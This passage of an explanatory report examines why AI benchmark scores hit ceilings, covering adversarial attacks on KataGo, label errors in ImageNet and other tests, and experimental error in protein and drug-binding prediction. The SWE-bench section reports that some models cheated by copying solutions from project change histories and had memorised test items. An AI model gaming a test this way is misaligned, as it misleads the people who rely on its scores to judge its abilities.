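| KataGo, May 2024, with still more | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
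| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The two May 2023 rows share one attacker and every other row has its own. The researchers trained some attackers for longer than others, so we can't use the table to rank the defences, but newly trained attackers got past all of them. The KataGo from the nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had already met. The transformer result makes the older network design an unlikely cause of the vulnerability, although the transformer program was weaker than KataGo. KataGo's own switch to transformers in 2026 therefore doesn't guarantee protection against ring attacks.

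KataGo has weaknesses besides the ring. Another attacker got the December 2023 version to give away two stones. KataGo could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position, and the attacker's group that had looked dead survived. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but it worked less well against deeper search.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually close the gap in the programs' defences, if researchers can find attacks using less computing power.

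### Do chess engines have similar blind spots?

Neither group attacked a chess engine. Wang and colleagues say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and leave other games to later work.

Correspondence chess gives some indirect evidence. Its players have a title to win and days to look for positions that engines misjudge, and Edwards's earlier wins came from such positions. Nobody has won that way in the finals since 2022. But opponents there also check their engines' moves, so a trap that would fool an unattended engine could fail. Also, a mistake that would lose a close game of Go often leaves a draw in chess. The best chess engines plausibly have no weakness as bad as KataGo's, but testing this properly would mean training an attacker against a frozen copy of Stockfish or Leela.

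### Average and worst-case strength

KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents rose faster than its ability to withstand attackers. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 version needs to search only about 64 positions a move to be superhuman. The May 2024 version was stronger still, but it lost 56% of its games to an attacker even while searching about a thousand times as many positions.

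KataGo's worst case did improve. The first ring attacker used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. The attacker that won 42% of its games after the nine rounds used 26% as much as the program it attacked. Another attacker, which used under 5%, won 81% of games when the same program searched 512 positions a move but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

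## How do wrong answers in a test limit the gains it can show?

Wrong reference answers lower the score that a flawless system would be expected to get on a test. Near that limit, a system can eliminate most of its remaining mistakes while its score hardly changes. Checkers have found wrong labels on about 12% of the pictures in the best-known image test, and errors in roughly 30% to 40% of the questions they examined in three difficult tests for language models. Some systems still score above the limit, in some cases because they have learned the errors too.

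### The noise ceiling

A test gives a mark when the system's answer matches the reference answer. Suppose a share e of the reference answers is wrong, and the system answers a share a of the questions correctly, doing equally well whether or not the reference is wrong. It then earns a mark only when it and the reference are both right:

score ≈ a × (1 − e)

A flawless system has a = 1, so its expected score is 1 − e, the noise ceiling. The formula is approximate because a system's wrong answer can match a wrong reference answer. Such matches are rare when there are 1,000 possible answers, but on a yes-or-no question they happen whenever the system and the reference are both wrong, which adds (1 − a) × e to the expected score.

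The table applies the formula to a test with 6% wrong references.

| True accuracy | Score on the test | True error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89.3% | 5% | 10.7% |
| 99% | 93.1% | 1% | 6.9% |
| 100% | 94.0% | 0% | 6.0% |

From the first row to the second, the system makes four fifths fewer errors, but its measured error rate falls by only about a third. Someone who saw only the second score would think the system still got 7% of the questions wrong.

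The gap between the two systems hardly shrinks in points, from 4.0 to 3.8. The formula also multiplies every system's score by the same number, so it can't change their order. If correcting the references reorders the systems, the errors were not independent of the systems tested.

Independence can fail in ways that lift a score above a × (1 − e), and even above the ceiling. A system may learn the habits of the people who wrote the answers, by training on other examples labelled in the same way. It may see the test's own answers in training. Or the test may be too lenient and pass answers that are wrong. (The formula also assumes that a reference is either right or wrong, whereas laboratory measurements are off by varying amounts.)

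### Errors in image tests

ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition since 2012, has 50,000 photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. Its makers searched the internet for each label and asked people whether the object appeared in the pictures. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) explains that people judged each label on its own, so they could accept "passenger car" for a school bus. A photograph of a desk with a screen and a keyboard got only one label, usually the search term.

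*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports label errors in ten widely used tests of images, text and sound. For each test, the researchers used a model to flag labels that clashed with its confident predictions. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged item, or each item in a sample for the two largest tests. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers accepted its label. The workers rejected about half of the flagged labels. By this method, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten tests, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a large collection of quick sketches.

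On ImageNet the method found 2,916 errors, or 5.8%. Experts then looked more slowly at a sample that included images the method had not flagged, and the estimate rose to nearly 20%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, have since relabelled all 50,000 images and put the share of wrong labels at about 12%. Much of the difference between these estimates comes from what each group counted as an error.

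| Who checked | What counted as an error | Share of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (Northcutt and colleagues) | A flagged label that most workers rejected | 5.8% |
| Experts (Northcutt and colleagues) | A wrong label, or a second label that fits equally well | about 19% |
| The same experts | A wrong label only | about 9% |
| Trained annotators (Volkov and colleagues) | A label that matches nothing they marked in the image | about 12% |

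Besides wrong labels, images with more than one valid label also limit scores, and a third of the images have more than one in Volkov and colleagues' annotations. On those images, a perfect system that named one of the valid objects at random would match the original label at most half the time. This system would score about 75% on the 48,114 images that show at least one of the 1,000 classes.

EVA-02, the strongest model tested, scored 91.3%. By the new labels, 8.6% of the original labels on these images were wrong and EVA-02 was right 91.4% of the time, so the formula predicts a score of at most 83.5%. EVA-02 scored higher because it reproduced the labellers' choices. Where the original label was valid, it named a valid object about 97% of the time. Even if it had chosen the original label in all those cases, they would have given it a score of only 88.5%. At least 1,370 of the answers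 marked correct must therefore have been on images with wrong labels, where EVA-02 gave the same wrong answer as the original label at least a third of the time. The true share is lower if some of the rejected labels were right, which is possible because the new annotators were not wildlife experts.

Beyer and colleagues found the same pattern six years earlier. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor and a keyboard, which are separate ImageNet labels. A system choosing at random among the correct labels would match the original label 30% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71% of the time.

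To see how much of the progress on ImageNet was real, Beyer and colleagues collected new labels that allowed several answers per image. Each extra point on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones for the weaker half of their models, but only 0.51 for the stronger half. The noise formula predicts that removing wrong references should make gains look slightly larger, not smaller. A more generous test leaves fewer errors to remove, which would shrink the gains somewhat, but it is hard to explain such a sharp drop that way. Part of the late progress probably came from models getting better at guessing the original labels.

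### What corrected labels did to rankings

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models and found that removing the label errors left the overall ranking essentially unchanged. But on the 1,428 images where workers had agreed on a different label, correcting the labels nearly reversed the ranking. On these images, NASNet fell from first to 29th, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first.

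Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the pattern of labelling mistakes. That fits EVA-02's results, but their method also favoured models that resembled one called ResNet-50, because the corrected labels on ImageNet were the ones ResNet-50 had predicted. ResNet-50 itself rose to second place on those labels.

Volkov and colleagues' relabelling avoids this problem because people annotated every image. The new labels changed the ranking of the ten models a little, with EfficientNetV2, which was trained on ImageNet's own labels, falling from third to fifth. The old labels had understated the accuracy of systems that never learned ImageNet's labelling quirks. Language models that accept images gained 5 to 6 points under the new labels, while models trained on ImageNet's labels gained at most 1.2. GPT-5.4's gap to EVA-02 shrank from 19 points to 14.

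Label errors can also decide whether a system has passed the best humans. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined a large Google model's mistakes on 20,000 ImageNet images for which earlier experts had listed several acceptable answers. The model scored 96.3%, which left 676 apparent mistakes. Five reviewers examined them all and discussed any they disagreed on. In 298 cases, they judged that the model's answer was correct, the answer was unclear or the reference was faulty. This raised the model's score to 97.9%, so almost half of its measured error had come from the test.

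People had labelled 1,000 of these images in an earlier study. On those, the best person scored 97.4% by the updated answers, the Google model 97.8% and a second model 98.6%. The Google model's lead over the person is four images. The person was still ahead on man-made objects but far behind on animals and plants, and about 40% of the Google model's real mistakes would be obvious to people. The reviewers had also re-examined only the images that the models got wrong, although an earlier panel had already checked the person's answers. The date when a model passed the best person on this test would therefore depend on who corrected the labels and which images they chose.

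### Speech transcription

Speech tests have the same weakness, because people who transcribe the same recording don't agree on every word. Testers use the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript.

In 2016 Microsoft researchers had professionals transcribe a standard set of recorded phone calls and measured an error rate of 5.9%. IBM researchers repeated this in 2017 with more checking and got 5.1%. Microsoft's system had an error rate of about 5.9%, so whether it had reached human level depended on how carefully the human transcribers had worked. Some of the errors in both studies were disagreements about mumbled or overlapping speech that no transcriber could settle. A system can also beat a careful person by learning the reference transcribers' conventions for hesitations such as "uh" and "um".

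### Audits of maths and science questions

FrontierMath is a set of difficult maths problems that expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed for Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch first estimated, from a second review of a random sample, that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the 350 in the set, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

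If a third of the answers were wrong, the noise ceiling would be about 67%. If every error that Epoch fixed had made the answer wrong, the ceiling would have been 58%. The corrected version raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts. The formula predicts this result when systems haven't learned the errors. They had less chance to learn them than with ImageNet because nearly all the problems are private, although OpenAI, which funded the test, has access to some of them.

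The first estimate was probably so low because a proper check takes so much work. Epoch says a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest ones take days. A reviewer who reads the author's solution without solving the problem independently can easily miss the author's mistakes.

Errors in Humanity's Last Exam are more systematic. The paper introducing the test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), describes 2,500 questions that experts in dozens of subjects wrote because models already scored above 90% on popular tests. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology with its own software and outside experts. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other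 20% depended on interpretation.

One cause was haste. The exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Ríos points to another, which is that the exam's makers chose questions that the best models got wrong. A question with a wrong reference answer nearly always passes such a filter, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail. If e is the share of wrong references among the submitted questions and a is the models' accuracy on the sound ones, the share of wrong references that survives is about

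e / (e + (1 − e) × (1 − a))

Suppose 5% of the reference answers submitted for a test are wrong, and the test keeps only questions where models' answers don't match the reference. If models can answer 80% of the sound questions, 21% of the remaining references are wrong. If they can answer 90%, the share rises to 34%. So even if question writers make errors at the same rate, new tests built this way will have a larger share of wrong answers as models improve.

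Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, found in its own check that experts disagreed with 18% of answers in a group of health-related subjects. The figure rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to reject an answer, so the rule for settling disagreements accounts for much of the gap between this check and FutureHouse's.

### Why models scored 80% on a coding test with 30% broken tasks

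SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report from an open-source project and asks it to fix the code. The model passes if its code passes hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Three experts reviewed each of the 500 problems before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. The best score later rose from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and OpenAI's researchers wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the test.

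*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. For example, one tried to import a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that the bug report had left out.

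The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model struggled with, the same kind of selection that spoiled Humanity's Last Exam. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the test. If the other 418 were sound and nobody could pass the faulty ones, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

Some models passed problems that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, worth 6.2 points on the test, about as much as the whole field had gained in six months. In one case the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the project had introduced it. The other models that OpenAI probed, from Anthropic and Google, could also reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes, so models had seen at least part of the test in training.

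OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, then found 200 broken tasks, while five engineers per task found 249. Those counts seem to limit scores to 73% and 66%, but the best model had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier.

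Part of the answer is that "broken" includes tasks whose tests are too lenient, which models can pass with an incomplete fix.

| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Broken tasks where lenient tests were the main fault | 30 | 69 |
| Highest score if models could pass lenient tasks but no other broken ones | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Further tasks the best model must have passed | 26 | 36 |

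Lenient tests raise the ceiling to only about 76%, so the best model also passed at least 26 to 36 tasks with other faults. It may have guessed some of the unstated requirements, since code in the same project often suggests what a new function should be called. A task counted as "broken" if it was unfair, even if a model could still pass it. Some models also cheated by copying solutions from the projects' change histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test for this reason. OpenAI had found less memorised material in SWE-bench Pro than in its predecessor, so copying during the test may matter more than memorising solutions in training.

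The audit limits what the score can show, but it doesn't erase the gains. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks were sound. Even if the best model passed every broken task, it solved at least 338 of the sound ones, or 70%. Eight months earlier, the best model had solved 170 tasks in total, which is at most 35% of the sound ones. Unless copying explains many of the passes on sound tasks, the real success rate at least roughly doubled. But the current rate could be anywhere from 70% to 100%, so the test can no longer separate the leading models.

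The count of lenient tests is also probably too low. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. Those records can reveal tests that reject correct answers, but a wrong answer that a test accepts is recorded as a success.

### What it costs to repair a test

Having several experts judge each item removes many errors, but it is slow. Northcutt and colleagues' experts spent 67 seconds on an image, compared with 5 seconds for crowd workers, and still agreed at first on only 77% of the images. At that pace, two experts checking all of ImageNet would need about 1,860 hours in total, roughly one person's working year. Proofs can take longer to grade. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes paid experts who spent two days together grading AI-written proofs, and some proofs were still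 borderline. Proofs that a computer can check would not need human graders, though Epoch AI warns that the formal statement of a problem may itself contain errors.

Extra judges help only if they make different mistakes. If five people each err independently on 10% of items, their majority vote will be wrong on fewer than 1%. But if they all share a misconception, the vote will be wrong as often as any one person. One ImageNet photo of a snake had the label "Saharan horned viper" until annotators for Volkov and colleagues traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder". Five more non-experts would probably not have caught the error, because the two species look almost identical.

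Even trained annotators could not finish labelling the images in one pass. Volkov and colleagues used seven, and had to rewrite their guidelines repeatedly to settle questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun. On a set of hard images where a language model's answer differed from theirs, the annotators accepted or added its answer about half the time. The team now uses model suggestions in a second round of checks. This is probably the best method available at that scale, but the suggestions may nudge people towards the labels that models tend to give.

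A test that accepts several answers for each item no longer marks valid answers wrong, but it is easier and its scores can't be compared with older results. Volkov and colleagues therefore also tested models on image crops that each contained one annotated object, so that each crop had a single correct answer. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91% to 78%, though removing the surroundings also made the objects harder to recognise. Lists of accepted answers also have to be updated for new models. In Vasudevan and colleagues' review, the first model gave 221 answers that no earlier model had given for those images, and the reviewers judged 140 of them correct. They had to repeat this work for a second model.

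Deleting faulty questions is the easiest repair, but it can favour the models used to find them. Suppose a test has 900 sound questions and 100 with wrong reference answers. Models A and B each answer 850 of the sound questions correctly and happen to match 50 of the wrong reference answers, so both score 90%. A tester checks only A's failures, finds the 50 wrong reference answers that A didn't match, and deletes those questions. A now has 900 marks out of 950, or 94.7%. If B's matches were unrelated to A's, B loses about 25 marks with the deleted questions and scores 92.1%, which is 2.6 points below A even though the two models are equally good.

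A test built from a model's failures can instead exaggerate later gains. Vasudevan and colleagues assembled 68 images on which Google's model and at least two of three others had made obvious mistakes. Google's model therefore scored zero, and the other three got between 9 and 24 right. A model that had not been used to select the images got 42. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that such a set puts the models used to select it at a disadvantage and may be easy for later ones.

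Checking a random sample, including items that every system got right, avoids both biases. Northcutt and colleagues' experts checked one unflagged image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes this way and found that 16% had a wrong label or a second label that fitted equally well. Such problems were 2.6 times as common among flagged images, so a tester with a fixed budget finds more errors by checking those but learns less about the test as a whole.

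## How does experimental error limit measured gains in science and medicine?

A protein has a definite shape, and a drug binds to it with a definite strength, but instruments measure both with some error, so even a perfect predictor disagrees slightly with almost every measurement. Experimental error affects every item a little, whereas wrong labels in an image test make a system lose all credit on a few items.

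Scores for predicting the shapes of single proteins have barely risen since 2020, partly because of experimental error. Predictions of how strongly drugs bind still seem to have room to improve. In medical imaging, the limit depends on who or what decides which diagnosis counts as correct.

### The square-root rule

Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of measurements that comes from real differences between the things measured. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 4, and the instrument adds random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The variance of the measurements is the sum of the squares, 16 + 9 = 25, so the reliability is 16/25, or 0.64.

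The highest correlation that a perfect predictor can expect with these measurements is the square root of their reliability:

√0.64 = 0.8

The errors are unrelated to the true values, so the covariance between the true values and the measurements equals the variance of the true values, 16. Dividing this by the product of their standard deviations, 4 and 5, gives a correlation of 16 / (4 × 5) = 0.8.

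Experimenters can estimate reliability by measuring everything twice and correlating the two sets of results. If reliability is 0.64, two experiments would be expected to correlate at 0.64, while a perfect predictor would correlate at 0.8 with either of them, because it adds no error of its own. A system that agrees with an experiment only as well as a repeat experiment would is therefore about as accurate as one experiment, and it can still improve. Similarly, if each measurement is typically off by 1 unit, two measurements typically differ by √2, or about 1.4 units, while a perfect predictor differs from each by 1.

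The rule assumes that the errors are unrelated to the predictions. A system trained on data from the same kind of instrument can learn the instrument's biases and score above the ceiling, as image models did when they learned the labellers' habits.

### The GDT score and the figure of 90

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) is a blind test held every two years. Teams receive the amino acid sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have not yet published, and independent assessors compare the predicted shapes with the experimental ones. The main score for a single protein is GDT_TS, which *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines as an average of four percentages. These are the shares of the protein's alpha carbons, one per amino acid, that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their experimental positions. An ångström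 is a ten-billionth of a metre. If 70% of the alpha carbons are within 1 Å, 92% within 2 Å, 98% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 90.

In the 2020 round of CASP, an assessment of protein structure prediction, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. CASP's organisers treated scores above about 90 as comparable to experiment. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) explains that experimental errors make a score of 100 very unlikely, and that the best predictions in earlier rounds levelled off at about 90 even for the easiest proteins. In 2020, predictions for about two thirds of the 96 targets scored above that level.

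The figure of 90 was therefore a rough inference from older methods. Nobody had obtained it by measuring the same proteins twice. It also wasn't a strict limit, since the best scores for the easiest targets in 2020 averaged about 95. There is some direct evidence that experimental error lowered scores, because predictions agreed less well with structures based on blurrier data. But the hardest proteins also tended to have the blurriest data, so Kryshtafovych and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effect of experimental error from that of difficulty.

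### AlphaFold against pairs of experiments

A better way to find the limit is to compare two experimental structures of the same protein. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) found 926 pairs of high-resolution crystal structures in which the same protein had crystallised in two different arrangements. They compared the differences within these pairs with the differences between AlphaFold's predictions and published structures.

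| | AlphaFold and experiment | Two experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Median difference in the position of the backbone | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| Side chains at least 1.5 Å apart | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains that clearly contradict the experimental data | 7% | 2% |

Side chains are the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the backbone and carry out much of the protein's chemistry. AlphaFold's figures for them cover only positions where its confidence was moderate to high.

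Terwilliger and colleagues also compared 102 AlphaFold predictions with electron density maps, which crystallographers use to build structures. The average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the published structures. The researchers made the maps with the help of AlphaFold predictions but without the published structures, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

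By these measures, AlphaFold had not reached the experimental limit. A predictor could also get closer to a crystal structure than the 0.6 Å between two crystals. If each crystal departs independently from a common shape, a prediction of that shape would be only about 0.4 Å from either one.

This conflicts with the CASP results less than it seems to. GDT_TS gives full marks to any atom within 1 Å, so a model with every atom 0.9 Å out of place would score 100, and no improvement could raise its score. Part of the ceiling on protein scores therefore exists because the measure is coarse. A stricter version, GDT_HA, uses distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å and can detect smaller gains. CASP's trend figures also take the best model submitted for each target, which makes the field look better than any one program.

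### Predictions that beat the first experiment

In some cases the prediction was closer to the truth than the structure used to grade it. The clearest is T1029, a 2020 target whose structure was determined by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which estimates distances between atoms in solution. The best prediction scored only 47 out of 100 against that structure, but AlphaFold2's model fitted the original NMR data better than the structure did. *Assessment of Prediction Methods for Protein Structures Determined by NMR in CASP14: Impact of AlphaFold2* describes how researchers then used the model to guide a new analysis of the data. The revised structure also did better on other quality checks, according to *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures*.

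A low score against an NMR structure sometimes reflects an error in the prediction rather than in the experiment. T1027, another target from 2020, moves a lot in solution, and AlphaFold2's model fitted the NMR data less well than the experimental structure did.

Crystallographers have also corrected errors, as with one 2020 target where a model showed that the experimenters had put part of the amino acid sequence in the wrong position. Cragnolini, Kryshtafovych and Topf (*Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14*, 2021) adjusted the best models to fit data from cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules. Some regions then fitted the data better than the reference structures did.

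Even an accurate crystal structure can differ from the protein's shape in a cell, because neighbouring molecules in the crystal press on it. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report on 105 amino acids, in seven targets, where the best models disagreed with experiment. Of these, 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. The models had no information about those neighbours, and in such regions their predictions were probably closer to the natural shape than the crystal structure was.

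### What later CASP rounds can still measure

For single proteins, the best scores rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, although DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 by then. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) attribute this to experimental uncertainty, which for most proteins leaves little room for predictions to match experiments more closely. The number of poor models did fall, so the test can still measure gains on difficult proteins. In 2024, the best score was under 90 for 21 targets or parts of targets, only three of which came from proteins smaller than 500 amino acids.

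The explanation is plausible for backbone positions but doesn't cover finer details. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* warns that a model with the right overall fold can still have the wrong side chains or loops, the prediction of which improved only subtly between 2022 and 2024.

Other parts of CASP have more room for measurable progress:

- **Protein complexes.** Scores for predicting which parts of two proteins touch rose sharply in 2022 and reached about 0.8 out of 1 in 2024. Nobody has measured the experimental limit, but the organisers think it is higher. Antibodies bound to their targets are especially hard, and predictions were poor for three of the eight such complexes in 2024.
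- **RNA.** Almost all predictions are inaccurate unless a related structure is already known. Neural networks did no better than older methods, probably because researchers have determined far fewer RNA structures than protein structures.
- **Drug-like molecules.** AlphaFold 3 placed about half of the small molecules within roughly 1 Å of their position in the experiment. The usual threshold for success is 2.5 Å, but the organisers think chemists would need about 1 Å.

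In a 2024 test, teams predicted the average density of water and ions around an RNA molecule, which two independent cryo-electron microscopy studies had already measured. The agreement between those studies gave an estimate of the best achievable score, and the predictions fell considerably short of it. That estimate may be too low, because by the square-root rule a perfect prediction might agree with each study better than the studies agree with each other.

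CASP changed its tests because of the plateau. Its *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein* (2026) says the 2026 round concentrates on areas where neural networks have not yet succeeded, including antibody complexes, RNA and DNA, drug-like molecules and proteins with several shapes. For single proteins, CASP asked for large proteins, membrane proteins and proteins with few known relatives.

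China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported on 30 November 2026 that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. Rankings only compare teams with each other, so they don't show whether accuracy has risen since 2024.

### How well laboratories agree on drug binding

Chemists describe how strongly a drug binds to a protein by its binding energy, in kilocalories per mole. A change of about 1.4 kcal/mol makes binding ten times stronger or weaker.

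*The maximal and current accuracy of rigorous protein-ligand binding free energy calculations* (Ross, Lu and colleagues, 2023) cites two earlier estimates of how closely repeated measurements of drug-protein binding agree. Repeated measurements in one company's records had a median standard deviation of 0.41 kcal/mol, or about a factor of two in binding strength. When different groups measured the same drug and protein, their results typically differed by 0.77 to 0.95 kcal/mol, a factor of roughly four to five. Errors can have mundane causes, as in one study where a compound's measured strength was wrong because glass containers absorbed it and plastic ones didn't.

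If two groups' measurements of the same binding energy typically differ by 0.77 to 0.95 kcal/mol, each group's own error is that figure divided by √2, or 0.54 to 0.67. Even a perfect predictor of single binding energies would appear to be off by that much. Drug designers usually want to know how much better one compound binds than another. That difference includes the errors of two measurements, which raises the minimum apparent error by a factor of √2, back to 0.77 to 0.95. The minimum could be lower if both compounds were measured in the same laboratory, since errors that affect them equally cancel out.

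The best-established predictors simulate the physics of gradually turning one molecule into another. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review, puts their error at roughly 1 kcal/mol. Errors from independent sources add as squares, so the method's own error can be estimated by subtraction:

own error = √(1² − floor²)

If experimental error sets a floor of 0.77 to 0.95 kcal/mol, the method's own error is only 0.3 to 0.6 kcal/mol. But if all the data came from one laboratory with an error of 0.41 per measurement, the floor would be 0.58 and the method's own error about 0.8. The same score could therefore mean that the method is nearly perfect or that it still has much room to improve.

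Ross and colleagues conclude that careful calculations can match the reproducibility of experiments. They worked at Schrödinger, which sells the software they tested, and they used compounds with known results. They also reviewed and sometimes changed the starting structures to find the best accuracy the program could reach. Errors will probably be larger for new compounds.

Blind predictions in CASP's 2024 round were much worse. Their Kendall's tau, a measure of how often two rankings agree, was 0.42, which means the predictions put about 71% of pairs of compounds in the right order. Giving teams the experimental structures of the complexes didn't help.

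Measurement error could explain such a low figure only if the compounds were very similar in strength, because reliability depends on how widely the true values vary. The table assumes an error of 0.6 kcal/mol per measurement and bell-shaped distributions.

| Standard deviation of true binding energies | Reliability | Highest expected correlation | Highest expected Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
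| 0.5 kcal/mol | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 1 kcal/mol | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 2 kcal/mol | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

Sets of compounds from drug companies usually vary by more than 0.5 kcal/mol, so most of the shortfall was probably the predictors' own error.

### Who decides the diagnosis

In medical imaging, the reference answer is often a specialist's opinion. If a panel's verdict defines the right answer, the panel automatically scores 100%. A system can outscore individual doctors but not the panel, and it is marked wrong whenever it notices something the panel missed.

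Studies of eye disease have tried using more reliable reference diagnoses. In 2018 Google researchers had three retina specialists discuss photographs of diabetic patients' eyes until they agreed on a diagnosis. A majority vote of ophthalmologists missed about 16% of the cases that the specialists had agreed were moderate or worse disease.

The researchers then adjusted their system using a small set of agreed diagnoses and gave it sharper images. The probability that it rated a randomly chosen diseased eye as more likely to be diseased than a randomly chosen healthy one rose from 93.4% to 98.6%. The sharper images contributed an unknown part of that gain.

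A medical AI system can be scored against patients' later diagnoses instead of a panel's judgment. In 2018, DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London tested a system that used three-dimensional scans of the retina to decide how urgently patients needed treatment. They took the reference diagnosis from each patient's records after later visits and tests. The system made errors for 5.5% of 997 patients, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists, who also saw photographs and clinical notes. The gap of about 12 patients could be chance, but the comparison was fairer than one against a panel because the specialists could be marked wrong too.

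Measuring the disease more accurately revealed a much larger lead for AI. In 2020, Google researchers trained a system to detect swelling of the central retina from ordinary photographs, using thickness measurements from three-dimensional scans as the reference. The system and the specialists each found about 85% of cases from the photographs, but the system correctly cleared 80% of eyes without swelling, compared with 45% to 50% for the specialists.

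Researchers can also score predictions against what later happens to patients. In 2020, DeepMind and Moorfields trained a system to predict whether a patient with advanced macular degeneration in one eye would develop it in the other within six months. It did better than five of six experts. But accuracy on such a test is limited too, because the outcome may depend partly on chance events after the scan that no one could predict from it.

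### Measuring gains above the ceiling

Repeating the measurements raises the highest correlation that can be expected. In the example with a reliability of 0.64, averaging four independent measurements cuts the error variance from 9 to 2.25, which raises reliability to 0.88 and the highest expected correlation from 0.8 to 0.94. Repeats in one laboratory reduce only random errors, so a compound that sticks to glass would need a different kind of test.

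Remeasuring everything is expensive, but researchers can compare two systems by remeasuring only the cases where they disagree most. If two programs predict the binding of 1,000 compounds and differ substantially on 40, careful new measurements of those 40 will show which program is more accurate, but not how accurate either is overall, because the 40 compounds are unusually hard to predict.

Comparing predictions with raw data avoids the errors people make when interpreting it. *Cryo‐EM Analysis in CASP16* reports that in 2022, ranking predictions by how well they fit the microscope's maps gave much the same order as the usual scores. This suggests that errors in building the reference structures had not distorted the rankings much.

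Crystallography offers a practical test of predicted protein structures. X-ray data alone don't contain everything needed to work out a structure, and one way to supply the missing information is to start from a model that is already close, typically within about 1.5 Å. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a trial on 215 proteins whose structures crystallographers had solved by other means, probably because no earlier model was close enough. AlphaFold's predictions worked as starting models for 208 of them.

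## Does progress depend on people still being ahead?

Errors in reference answers and measurements can hide a program's gains. The gains could also stop near human level, because people may supply the examples a program learns from, grade its output, or end funding for the work once it beats a champion.

Programs that only copy people tend to stop near human level, and the best evidence for this comes from Go. Programs get well past that level when something other than human opinion determines whether they succeeded. The evidence that human graders hold programs back is weaker. Losing a sponsor probably set Go programs back about three years but had little effect on chess programs.

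### Human games against self-play

To test what self-play added, Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves of strong players on KGS, an online Go server. AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself.

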